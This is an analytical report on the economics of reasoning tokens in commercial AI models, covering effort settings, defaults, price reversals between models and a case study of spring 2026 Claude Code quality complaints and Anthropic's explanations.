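These are the companies' own comparisons, on tasks they chose to publicise. Outside measurements are more mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 and scored four points higher on its index. The firm's earlier figures, which Willison quotes, showed that Google's September 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite used 24% and 50% fewer output tokens than the versions they replaced.

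Fewer tokens do not always mean less waste, because a stronger model may need fewer steps. Still, a provider that mainly wanted long traces would be unlikely to train its models to write shorter ones and then advertise the change. Shorter traces can also be in a provider's financial interest, because it can charge more per token and spends less on serving each subscriber.

### What overthinking reveals about motive

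Commercial incentives alone don't seem to explain overthinking, because open models overthink too. R1 and QwQ did so even though they showed their traces and anyone could run them without paying the developer for tokens. DeepSeek did sell access to R1 by the token, so it had some commercial incentive, but Liu and colleagues saw the same unnecessary growth in a small model they had trained for an experiment, with no customers to bill.

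Closed models mostly had shorter traces than open ones in these comparisons, the opposite of what we would expect if the wish to bill for more tokens were the main cause of overthinking. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, o3 used about a seventh as many thinking tokens on easy questions as the largest Qwen3 model. GPT-5 was the most accurate model and used the fewest tokens in the puzzle study that compared it with three open models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that Nous Research, a developer of open models, found in 2025 that closed frontier models used substantially fewer tokens than open ones.

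This evidence is good reason to think that overthinking usually begins as a side effect of training, but it is weaker evidence about why overthinking continues. Outsiders cannot tell a provider that is in no hurry to fix it from one that tried and could not shorten the reasoning without losing accuracy. The second explanation is often plausible, because many shortening methods made models worse at hard problems.

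These tests also don't rule out padding by a particular provider. A closed model could use fewer tokens than R1 and still generate more than its developer knows are necessary. Stronger evidence of padding would be a training reward for length, a hidden instruction to keep reasoning, or longer traces for customers who pay by the token than for subscribers using the same model at the same setting. The first two would be in the provider's internal records. An outsider could check the third only if the provider reported accurate token counts for both groups.

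## Effort settings and their defaults

In the market model, the buyer got long reasoning because it had no way to order less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do let developers order less, through an effort setting on each request. Each company also chooses the default level, which applies when the developer omits the setting.

| Provider | Levels | Default | Can the buyer switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
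| OpenAI | Up to seven, from none to max, depending on the model | Medium on GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | On some models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Five on the newest models, from low to max | High on most models, medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | On Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, but not on Opus 5.5 |
| Google (Gemini 4) | Low, medium and high, plus xhigh on Hydrogen | Medium on Argon and Carbon, high on Hydrogen | No level below low |

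None of these levels corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. OpenAI notes that, at the same level, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on hard ones. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude at low effort may skip thinking on an easy request but will still think about a hard one.

Anthropic's effort setting covers the whole response, including tool calls, so an agent at low effort may do less work as well as less thinking. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort in long agent prompts.

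### From token budgets to levels

Anthropic and Google both used to let developers request a specific number of thinking tokens. Anthropic deprecated this thinking budget on Claude Opus 4.6 and removed it from Opus 4.7, according to notes by a developer writing as spinchange.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a developer could set a thinking budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the maximum was 24,576, and a budget of zero turned thinking off. If the developer set no budget, the model adjusted its thinking automatically, up to 8,192 tokens, according to *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of Google Cloud's thinking guide. These budgets were also approximate. An older edition of Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that the model might exceed its budget or fall short of it.

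Google replaced the budget with levels in Gemini 3. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, said the new setting controls the maximum depth of thinking. Even the lowest level, minimal, did not guarantee that thinking was off.

Effort levels help buyers whose requests vary, since a token budget that suits a hard problem is far too large for an easy one. But buyers who choose a level such as medium effort no longer have a requested number of tokens to compare with the usage record. When developers set budgets in tokens, one who asked for 4,000 and found 9,000 in the record knew that the model had overrun.

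The companies' guides describe the levels mostly in words. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic states that high effort already provides most of the gain in capability, and that gains above that level are uneven. Outside tests, such as those in the previous section, give better figures.

Such results don't carry over well from one model to the next. Anthropic says that a given effort level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often beats earlier models set to xhigh. A careful buyer therefore has to repeat its tests with every new model.

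### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it took more of the choice away from users. A program called a router judged how hard each message was and sent it to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Users could influence the router by asking for careful thought, and OpenAI soon let them choose manually. Developers using the API still chose the model and the effort themselves.

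Most paying ChatGPT users had a flat-fee subscription, so OpenAI saved money whenever the router picked the fast model. A user who got a shallow answer could not tell whether the router had misclassified the question or OpenAI had tuned the router to save money. OpenAI's newer models raise a milder version of the same problem because they adjust how long they reason within the effort level the buyer sets.

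### How the defaults have moved

Default effort settings on metered plans have moved both up and down. If providers used defaults to sell more reasoning, we would expect them to be high and stay high. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium, GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning, and GPT-5 pro offered only high, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. GPT-5.5 then returned to medium.

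Anthropic lowered its default effort setting from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. Google set the default to high on Gemini 3.1 Pro and to medium on Gemini 4 Argon. These changes look like only weak evidence against overselling, because medium on a new model may use as many tokens as high did on an old one. A provider short of computing capacity would also have a reason to lower its defaults.

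Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits the suspicion better, because its default is high but Anthropic recommends medium for most applications. Anthropic also advises developers to set the level explicitly "to avoid unexpected latency". A customer who leaves the setting alone therefore pays for more reasoning than Anthropic recommends for most applications. Opus 4.7 also defaults to high, but Anthropic recommends a higher level, xhigh, for coding. When Anthropic released that model, it made xhigh the default in Claude Code, where many users pay a flat fee, as All Things How reported. These defaults show no consistent bias towards the level that earns more.

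Subscribers to the Claude app can also choose an effort level. Anthropic tells them that low and medium "stretch your usage further", so for these users the setting is mainly a way to make their usage allowance last longer.

### Answers cut off by a cap

A cap on output tokens is a firm but crude limit, because the answer comes after the reasoning and is cut off first when the model reaches the cap.

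The ship problem from the first section shows what this costs. The model o4-mini used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, at $4.40 per million:

| Cap on output | What the developer receives | Output charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 tokens | Nothing | $0.0110 |
| 2,800 tokens | Slightly over half of the answer | $0.0123 |
| 3,000 tokens | The whole answer | $0.0130 |

With the lowest cap, the developer pays 85% of the full output charge and gets no text. If the developer raises the cap and reruns the request, and the second run is as long as the first, the two attempts together cost $0.0240, nearly double the cost of running it once with the higher cap.

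The model does not shorten its reasoning as it approaches the cap. A newer edition of Google's *Gemini thinking* says the cutoff does not affect how the model allocates its thinking, and suggests lowering the thinking level instead of setting a small cap. When an answer is cut off, Anthropic advises developers to raise the cap if the request needed the reasoning and to lower the effort if it didn't. Without the trace, it can be hard to tell whether the reasoning was needed.

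High effort also requires large caps. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Opus 5 at its top two effort levels, and setting 128,000 for agentic coding with Sonnet 5.5. Limits this high stop a runaway request but do little to control ordinary spending. They do even less for an agent, because the cap applies separately to each request in a loop of tool calls. Anthropic also offers a budget for the whole loop, but it is only advisory.

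### A model of the default

Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model what a provider gains from choosing the default. The provider sets a price per token and a default number of reasoning tokens. The buyer can keep the default, choose another number, or leave. Accuracy depends on the number of reasoning tokens *r*:

accuracy = *D* + *A*(1 − e^(−*br*))

Here *D* is the accuracy without reasoning, *A* is the most that reasoning can add, and *b* sets how quickly the gain arrives. Each extra token helps less than the one before. Suppose a correct answer is worth *v* to the buyer. The next token then adds *vAb*e^(−*br*) in value, and costs the buyer its price *p* plus the cost of waiting for it. The buyer does best by stopping where the two are equal:

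best *r* = (1/*b*) × ln[*vAb* ÷ (*p* + latency cost per token)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the buyer is better off with no reasoning.

Take a buyer for whom a correct answer is worth $1, with *A* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.001. Let the price be $0.00001 per token, or $10 per million, and the cost of waiting the same. The first reasoning token is worth $0.0004 and costs $0.00002, a ratio of 20, so the best choice is 1,000 × ln 20, or about 3,000 tokens. Compare this with a default of 6,000:

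| | Buyer's best choice | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 2,996 | 6,000 |
| Accuracy added | 38.0 points | 39.9 points |
| Value of that accuracy | $0.380 | $0.399 |
| Charge for reasoning | $0.030 | $0.060 |
| Cost of waiting | $0.030 | $0.060 |
| What the buyer gains | $0.320 | $0.279 |

The default setting adds accuracy worth two cents to the buyer but costs six cents more, leaving the buyer about four cents worse off. The buyer will keep the default only if not having to choose a setting is worth at least that much.

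The provider can also set the default above the buyer's best choice when the convenience of not choosing is worth less to the buyer, because a few hundred tokens more or less near that choice hardly change what the buyer gains. If avoiding the choice is worth a tenth of a cent, the buyer will accept a default of up to about 3,330 tokens. If it is worth one cent, the limit is about 4,190, which raises the charge for reasoning by 40%.

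A provider's default effort setting changes how much reasoning a buyer gets only if the buyer values not having to choose. A buyer who places no value on that convenience keeps the default only if it matches their own best choice and changes it otherwise, so they get the same amount of reasoning either way. Gundogan and colleagues prove this in general.

The provider picks the longest default the buyer will accept if each token earns more than it costs to generate and deliver, and the shortest if each token loses money and the loss outweighs what the provider gains from better answers. In the example, a buyer who values convenience at 4.1 cents would accept any default from about 1,475 to 6,000 tokens. The same buyer inertia can therefore let a provider sell too many tokens under metered billing or supply too few under a flat fee.

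The best number of reasoning tokens changes less than the price does. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon cost $10 per million output tokens, the price used in the example, until Google doubled the rate at the end of November 2026. In the example, doubling the price lowers the best choice only from about 3,000 tokens to 2,590, so the charge for reasoning rises from 3.0 to 5.2 cents even for a buyer who adjusts perfectly.

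### How well the model fits real services

Gundogan and colleagues tested the accuracy formula on two small open models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model trained on R1's outputs. They ran the models on five mathematics and science benchmarks with enforced amounts of reasoning. Accuracy generally rose with more reasoning and then levelled off, consistent with the assumption behind the formula.

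Some tasks needed far more reasoning than others to achieve the same share of the possible improvement. According to the fitted curves, Qwen got half of its possible improvement from about 260 reasoning tokens on school mathematics (GSM8K), but needed about 6,100 on competition problems (AIME 2025). With the $1 value and the worked example's costs, the buyer's best choice would be about 1,700 tokens for GSM8K and 12,600 for AIME. No fixed default could suit both, which is a good argument for models that adjust how much they reason to the task.

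The researchers then calculated the default reasoning length that a profit-seeking provider would set for Qwen. On all five benchmarks, this default was longer than the buyer would have chosen at that price, and on two the buyer would have chosen no reasoning at all. But these results depend on economic figures that the researchers assumed. They assumed that the convenience of keeping the default was worth 2% of the value of a correct answer, and nobody has measured what it is worth to real customers.

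The model has only one provider, so a dissatisfied buyer can leave but cannot switch to a rival. Competition would probably limit the provider's freedom, though buyers who stay with one company out of habit would restore some of it. Longer reasoning also never lowers accuracy in the model, which excludes harmful overthinking. Finally, the provider in the model enforces the chosen number of tokens exactly, whereas a commercial effort level only influences that number.

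The assumption of full information matters most. The buyer in the economic model knows *A* and *b* and can work out the best choice at once. A real buyer has to find them by testing, and until then may sensibly keep the default because the provider has already tested the AI model. A default can therefore influence uninformed buyers even if they wouldn't mind choosing.

### How much control buyers get back

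In the market model, effort settings solve much of the problem for large buyers. Suppose finding the right level costs $500 in staff time and test requests, and saves the four cents per request from the worked example. The testing pays for itself after about 12,000 requests. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day recovers the cost in just over a day. A person who sends 20 a day would need about 20 months, by which time the model would probably be obsolete, so defaults matter most for small customers.

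Changing the effort level partway through a conversation can add to the bill, because it can invalidate the cached input and the buyer then loses the discount on it. In Anthropic's demonstration, switching from medium to low made the server process 3,546 cached tokens again. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, describes the same effect with OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a way to avoid this on some newer models, and developers can also avoid it by choosing one level at the start and keeping it.

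Buyers can only choose among the effort levels a provider offers, however thoroughly they test them. If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, low effort is the minimum for every task. A provider could also lengthen the reasoning at every level without renaming them. Developers can watch for this by sending a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and logging the reported reasoning tokens, but they have to rely on the provider to count those tokens accurately.

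## Why a cheaper price per token can mean a higher bill

Developers often compare models by list price, because every provider publishes it. The number of tokens a model will use is harder to find out, and it can matter more. Take two invented models that write equally long answers to the same problem:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $20 | $10 |
| Reasoning tokens | 1,600 | 5,600 |
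| Answer tokens | 400 | 400 |
| Output charge | $0.040 | $0.060 |

Model B's list price per token is half of model A's, but it uses three times as many tokens, so it costs 50% more. It would be cheaper only if it used less than twice as many tokens as model A.

Sometimes a lower price per token does lead to a lower bill. *PoTRE* (2026) describes a method for making models reason more thoroughly. On Gemini 3 Flash, the method used about three times as many output tokens as the researchers estimated for a rival system on Gemini 3 Pro. Flash cost a quarter as much per token, so the bill was 22% lower, and more of the answers were right.

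### The price reversal study

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model with the lower list price costs more to use. They ran eight models on the same tasks and multiplied the tokens each one used by its list prices. The first version, from March, covered nine tasks, including competition mathematics, programming and factual questions. The May revision covered twelve and added agents.

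The researchers ranked models by the sum of their listed input and output prices. This is crude because most of the charge is for output, but ranking the March models by output price alone gives almost the same order.

In the May revision, the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of 336 comparisons, and in the most extreme case it cost 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks. If both models had a similar mix of input and output tokens, Flash must have used about seven times as many.

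The March version compared Flash with the older GPT-5.2 and gives the cost of each task:

| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | $16 | $69 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | $176 | $253 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | $163 | $51 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | $219 | $35 |
| All nine tasks | $643 | $527 |

Flash cost more than GPT-5.2 on only four of the nine tasks, and its higher total is due to MMLU-Pro. Its bill for that benchmark works out to roughly 24,000 tokens per multiple-choice question, compared with about 800 for GPT-5.2. Without MMLU-Pro, Flash would have been cheaper overall. Flash would have cost a buyer three quarters less than GPT-5.2 for short factual questions, but three times as much for programming problems.

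The 28-fold difference is less meaningful than it looks because, in the March data, it comes from comparing Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers ran without extended thinking. Haiku is also involved in 25 of the 55 reversals they counted in March, and leaving it out lowers the reversal rate from 22% to 16%. Among models that all reasoned, the researchers' most striking example is Flash, which cost six times as much as GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro.

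They also ran each model at a single reasoning setting and did not take the quality of the answers into account. A buyer who has to repeat failed requests should compare

cost per correct answer = average cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If model A solved 90% of its problems and model B 80%, their costs per correct answer would be 4.4 and 7.5 cents, a wider gap than the one between their bills. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) calculated this figure for 30 competition problems. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Each of the two additional answers therefore cost nearly $3, and a difference of two problems could easily be chance.

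### Separating price, reasoning and turns

In March, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause by setting the charge for reasoning tokens to zero and recalculating every bill. Among 28 pairs of models, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. For example, GPT-5.2 and Flash both solved a competition problem about a lottery, with final answers of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Flash used 11,749. As a result, GPT-5.2 cost 1.4 cents and Flash cost 3.7 cents.

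The May revision uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the things that jointly produced it. Price and quantity are multiplied together, so the effect of changing one depends on whether the other has already changed. The Shapley value averages each change's effect over every possible order.

Going from model A to model B in the first example raises the charge by two cents. The two possible orders divide this differently:

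| Order | Effect of the lower price | Effect of the extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Change the price first | −$0.02 | +$0.04 |
| Change the tokens first | −$0.06 | +$0.08 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −$0.04 | +$0.06 |

The lower price saves four cents but the extra tokens cost six, which makes the bill two cents higher. Both models' answers are the same length, so the extra tokens are all reasoning tokens.

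Chen and colleagues attribute the reversals on single-exchange tasks mainly to reasoning tokens. One model may use ten times as many as another on the same query. For agents, the number of turns also matters and can also differ tenfold. This attribution identifies which quantity made the bill larger, but not why the model used more tokens.

Turns are expensive because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each turn. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, ten turns use 55,000 input tokens in total and twenty use 210,000, so doubling the turns nearly quadruples the input. Caching discounts make much of that input cheaper.

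Gemini 3.5 Flash has a lower price per token than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on a test of agents it needed 49 turns per task, compared with 23 for 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the resulting input made Flash more expensive to test. A developer complained about this on Google's forum, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash is actively penalizing developers who write good, efficient prompts*, and quoted benchmark costs of $1,552 for Flash and $892 for 3.1 Pro. The developer seems to have missed that Flash had the lower list price, because the post lists 3.1 Pro at half the price given in Chen and colleagues' table.

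### The same request at different prices

The cost of the same request also varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 competition problems to three models six times. On average, the longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

This makes the cost of a single request hard to forecast. The researchers predicted it from the costs of similar earlier prompts, with an average error of 3.1 cents. Always guessing the model's average cost gave an error of 4.0 cents, and accounting for prompt length barely helped.

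A monthly bill is easier to predict because random variation partly cancels out. The standard deviation between runs of the same problem averaged 29% of the mean. For the total of 100 such runs, it would be 2.9%, since relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The main remaining uncertainty is which requests the buyer's customers will send.

Variation in token counts also makes a false bill harder to detect. Suppose a provider reports 3,000 reasoning tokens for a request, and the buyer repeats it and gets 1,200. Accurately reported counts also differ by about this ratio of 2.5. If a provider began adding 20% to every count, a buyer would need about 40 runs of the same prompt before the change and 40 after it to detect the rise reliably. Even then, the buyer could not tell whether the model was reasoning for longer or the provider was over-reporting. If the provider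 had inflated its counts from the beginning, there would be no rise to detect.

Moon's experiment shows how hard such differences are to interpret. He sent the 30 problems to Claude Sonnet 5 five times with the effort set to high and five times without the setting. Anthropic documents high as the default, so both versions should cost the same. The calls with an explicit setting cost 15% more on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. We can't tell from the bills whether the two requests differ in some undocumented way or whether this is one of the occasional false positives expected with such intervals.

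### Printers, ink and reasoning tokens

Customers see longer reasoning only in the bill, so a provider could halve its list price, let the number of tokens triple, and attract customers with the lower price while charging them more.

Economists call a cost that buyers tend to overlook a "shrouded attribute". Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, use the example of printer ink. Sellers can profit from cheap printers and expensive cartridges if enough customers forget about the ink. Hiding the price would gain sellers nothing if every customer realised that a hidden price is probably a high one.

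Competition may not correct this, because of what Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and a cartridge costs $20. One firm sells the printer for $70 and the cartridge for $50, while an honest rival charges $100 and $20. Customers pay $120 either way. If the rival advertises that the first firm's ink is overpriced, customers who learn this can buy the $70 printer and get a $20 cartridge from an independent supplier. The rival has then paid to educate customers who still buy their printers from the first firm. Uninformed customers, who keep buying the $50 cartridges, subsidize the low printer price for informed ones.

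Buyers see the price per token before they know how many reasoning tokens a model will use, so those who look only at the price may choose the model that costs more overall. Informed buyers can benefit from a low list price by using a model only for tasks on which it generates few reasoning tokens, such as short factual questions with Gemini 3 Flash.

But reasoning tokens lack the feature of printer ink that makes shrouding last, because nobody can buy a closed model's answer from one company and its reasoning from a cheaper supplier. A lower effort setting avoids some of the cost but may give a worse answer. A provider whose model has a high list price but uses few tokens can therefore win customers by explaining this, because that model is often the informed customer's best choice. Also, a cheap printer is worth selling at a loss because the ink has a high markup, whereas a reasoning token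 is billed at the same published price as any other output token. The theory gives a good reason to expect some buyers to misjudge costs, but a weaker one to expect competitors to stay silent about it.

The price reversal study does not show that any provider made its models reason longer to make up for a low price. Small, cheap models may need more tokens to reach an answer.

### Published comparisons of cost per task

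When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, it published a chart of model quality against cost per task. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart. He describes the price cuts that OpenAI and Anthropic made over the following months as a response to each other and to cheap open models.

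Independent evaluators publish such figures too. Artificial Analysis displays cost per task on its home page next to intelligence and speed. To calculate it, the firm adds up the charges for input, cached input, reasoning and answers in each of its tests, divides by the number of tasks, and takes a weighted average over the tests. Its results often differ from what list prices suggest:

- In autumn 2026, Qwen3.8-Max charged $6 per million output tokens and GPT-6 Astra $50, but Qwen cost $10.02 per task and Astra $6.24, as MindsHub's *LLM Cost per Task* reports. Qwen also scored much lower.
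- GPT-6 Astra's launch price was 2.5 times the current price of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the two cost about the same. On the firm's general index it also used fewer tokens, but too few were saved to offset the price.
- GPT-6.2 Sol has a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's list price and matches its score at about 15% of the cost per task, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November.

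These comparisons put pressure on providers, because a model that wastes tokens looks expensive in public. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. Technical progress could explain much of that decline without any effect from published comparisons, but the decline makes it unlikely that providers have been cancelling out their price cuts with longer reasoning.

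A benchmark's average cost per task is still a poor forecast of a particular buyer's bill. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index and costs $6.24 on the current one. The list price is the same, but the cost per task rose because the firm replaced many of the tests. The index now gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a mix that few companies' own requests will match.

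The difference can be large for coding agents, which reread the same conversation many times. Woolf estimates that cached input accounts for 96% to 99% of these agents' token spending, and that Anthropic's 75% cut to the cached price for Claude Fable 5.1 therefore saves 70% to 75%. Artificial Analysis measured a 20% increase in cost per task for the same model, which could be just as accurate for the firm's own mix of tests. The firm had helped Anthropic evaluate the model before its release, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), but still published the unflattering figure.

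Buyers can get a more relevant figure by running a sample of their own tasks, and even a small test can reveal a big difference. In *Benchmark*, a developer on Google's forum compared three models using 36 requests. The open model Gemma 4 had the lowest list price but cost about four times as much per reply as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because it generated thousands of reasoning tokens for each answer. The developer could see this in the usage records after spending less than five cents.

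## Claude Code in spring 2026: lower effort and hidden reasoning

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that they were getting too little reasoning. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. Pro and Max subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use it, up to a usage limit. Other customers pay by the token, which gives them reason to worry about being sold too much reasoning. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the product. A fourth change, which hid Claude's thinking, made it harder for users to work out what was wrong.

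### What changed and when

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) and its *Changelog* (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | Claude Code stops displaying thinking | Few people read it, and skipping the summaries saves time | No, but users can switch the display back on |
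| 4 March | Default effort falls from high to medium | Long waits, and usage limits that ran out sooner | 7 April for some customers, later for others |
| 26 March | Claude Code clears old thinking from idle sessions, and a bug makes it keep doing so | Resuming a session becomes faster and cheaper | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction limits the length of Claude's messages | Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy | 20 April |

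The date of the display change is the least clear. Claude Code requested it with the label `redact-thinking-2026-02-12`, so Anthropic presumably built it in February. But in one heavy user's logs, all the thinking was still visible on 4 March, and none was visible from 12 March onwards. Anthropic didn't mention the change in its February release notes. In the notes for 1 April, it said that Claude Code no longer generates thinking summaries by default in interactive sessions.

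Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high effort as the default. Some users then reported that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the new default and announced the change in its release notes and in a dialog inside Claude Code. Most users kept it, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. One developer on Hacker News wrote that he lost about a day's work because he had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived".

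Anthropic's account dates the reversal to 7 April, but according to that day's release notes, high effort returned only for Team and Enterprise accounts and for customers using an API key or a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the flat-fee Pro and Max plans who used Opus 4.6 waited at least 13 days longer, until the version described in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, which came out after 20 April.

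On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles Claude's earlier reasoning, which it normally sends back with every turn so that the model has the reasons for its edits. Caching makes this cheap, but Anthropic removes the cached input after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after an hour, the model would have to process the whole conversation again at full cost, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept dropping it on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Claude continued without the reasons for its approach, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. Dropping the reasoning also caused more cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

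Idle sessions may be common for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

On 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude to limit the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. The limits applied to the text Claude wrote for the user, not to its reasoning. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. In later, broader testing, the instruction lowered scores on one test by 3%, and Anthropic removed it.

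### Laurenzo's analysis

In the best-known complaint, posted on GitHub, a user wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the user as Stella Laurenzo, who works for the chip maker AMD. Under the title *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) also posted the statistical analysis she published, noting that Claude had produced it from his own logs.

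The analysis covers 6,852 session files, dated 30 January to 1 April, from four programming projects. The files contain 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, each one stretch of reasoning. The text was missing from 10,725 of the blocks.

Every block still had a signature, the string of characters that holds the encrypted thinking, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. Longer reasoning should therefore produce a longer signature. In the 7,146 blocks that had both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The published figures imply a fixed conversion:

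estimated length of thinking ≈ 0.38 × length of signature

A signature of 1,560 characters, for example, becomes an estimate of 589 characters of thinking. The estimated medians fell sharply in February:

| Period | Estimated median per block | Text visible in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters | All |
| Late February | 720 | All |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 | Nearly all |
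| From 12 March | 600 | None |

Claude's behaviour changed too. It read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

### What the signatures can show

Nearly all of the drop in thinking length happened while the thinking text was still visible, so anyone with these logs could have measured it without signatures. Only the claim that thinking stayed short after Anthropic hid it depends on the signature method. The median length barely changed between early March and the period after 12 March, so the data give no sign that Anthropic used the display change to conceal a new cut.

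The estimates for the hidden period assume that the conversion stayed the same, which nobody could check once the text was gone. If Anthropic had changed what it put into the signature, the estimated length would have changed even if the reasoning had not. The visible text used for the calibration was also a summary, as McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, so the figure of 600 characters is an estimate of the summary's length. The percentage fall could still be about right if the summariser shortened the reasoning by a similar proportion throughout.

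The median thinking block can get much shorter while the total reasoning per task barely changes. Suppose a task used to take two thinking blocks of 2,200 characters each and now takes seven of 600. The median falls by 73%, but the total falls only from 4,400 characters to 4,200. The median can also understate a drop in reasoning, because a turn with no reasoning has no thinking block and isn't counted.

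The choice of baseline also makes the comparison hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code on 5 February, in the middle of the "before" period. It can use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and Anthropic says the switch to this mode happened on 9 February, the day after the baseline ends. The analysis may therefore largely compare two ways of setting how long the model thinks, rather than the same system before and after a cut in thinking.

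The evidence linking shorter thinking to worse work is weaker still. In early March the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. His script for catching Claude stopping too early or dodging responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added the phrases it searches for in response to incidents, so the earlier zero is little evidence that these problems were absent before. The analysis reports that requests rose 80-fold from February to March, but it counts only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts in February. Each prompt needs at least one request, so the February count is almost certainly incomplete.

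The analysis also suggests that Anthropic rationed thinking according to load. After the text disappeared, the highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the 8.8 figure depends on one hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with only 50, the ratio falls to about 2.6.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. Her data end on 1 April, before the length instruction and less than a week after the clearing bug began. The median had already fallen by about three quarters when the lower default came on 4 March. None of the three causes explains the February fall, the largest change in the data. That fall could have been harmless if adaptive thinking mostly skipped thought that Claude did not need.

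### Anthropic's replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered the GitHub complaint and posted his reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He called the display change "UI-only", meaning that it did not affect the reasoning or the thinking budget. It made Claude Code faster because the server no longer had to generate summaries. He suggested that Claude might have mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking when it analysed the logs. His caution about the blank text is fair, but it does not address the estimate based on signatures.

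Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking and the medium effort default to explain the earlier fall. He said adaptive thinking was generally better than a fixed budget, and that medium effort was a good compromise between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. Users could turn off adaptive thinking and change the effort level.

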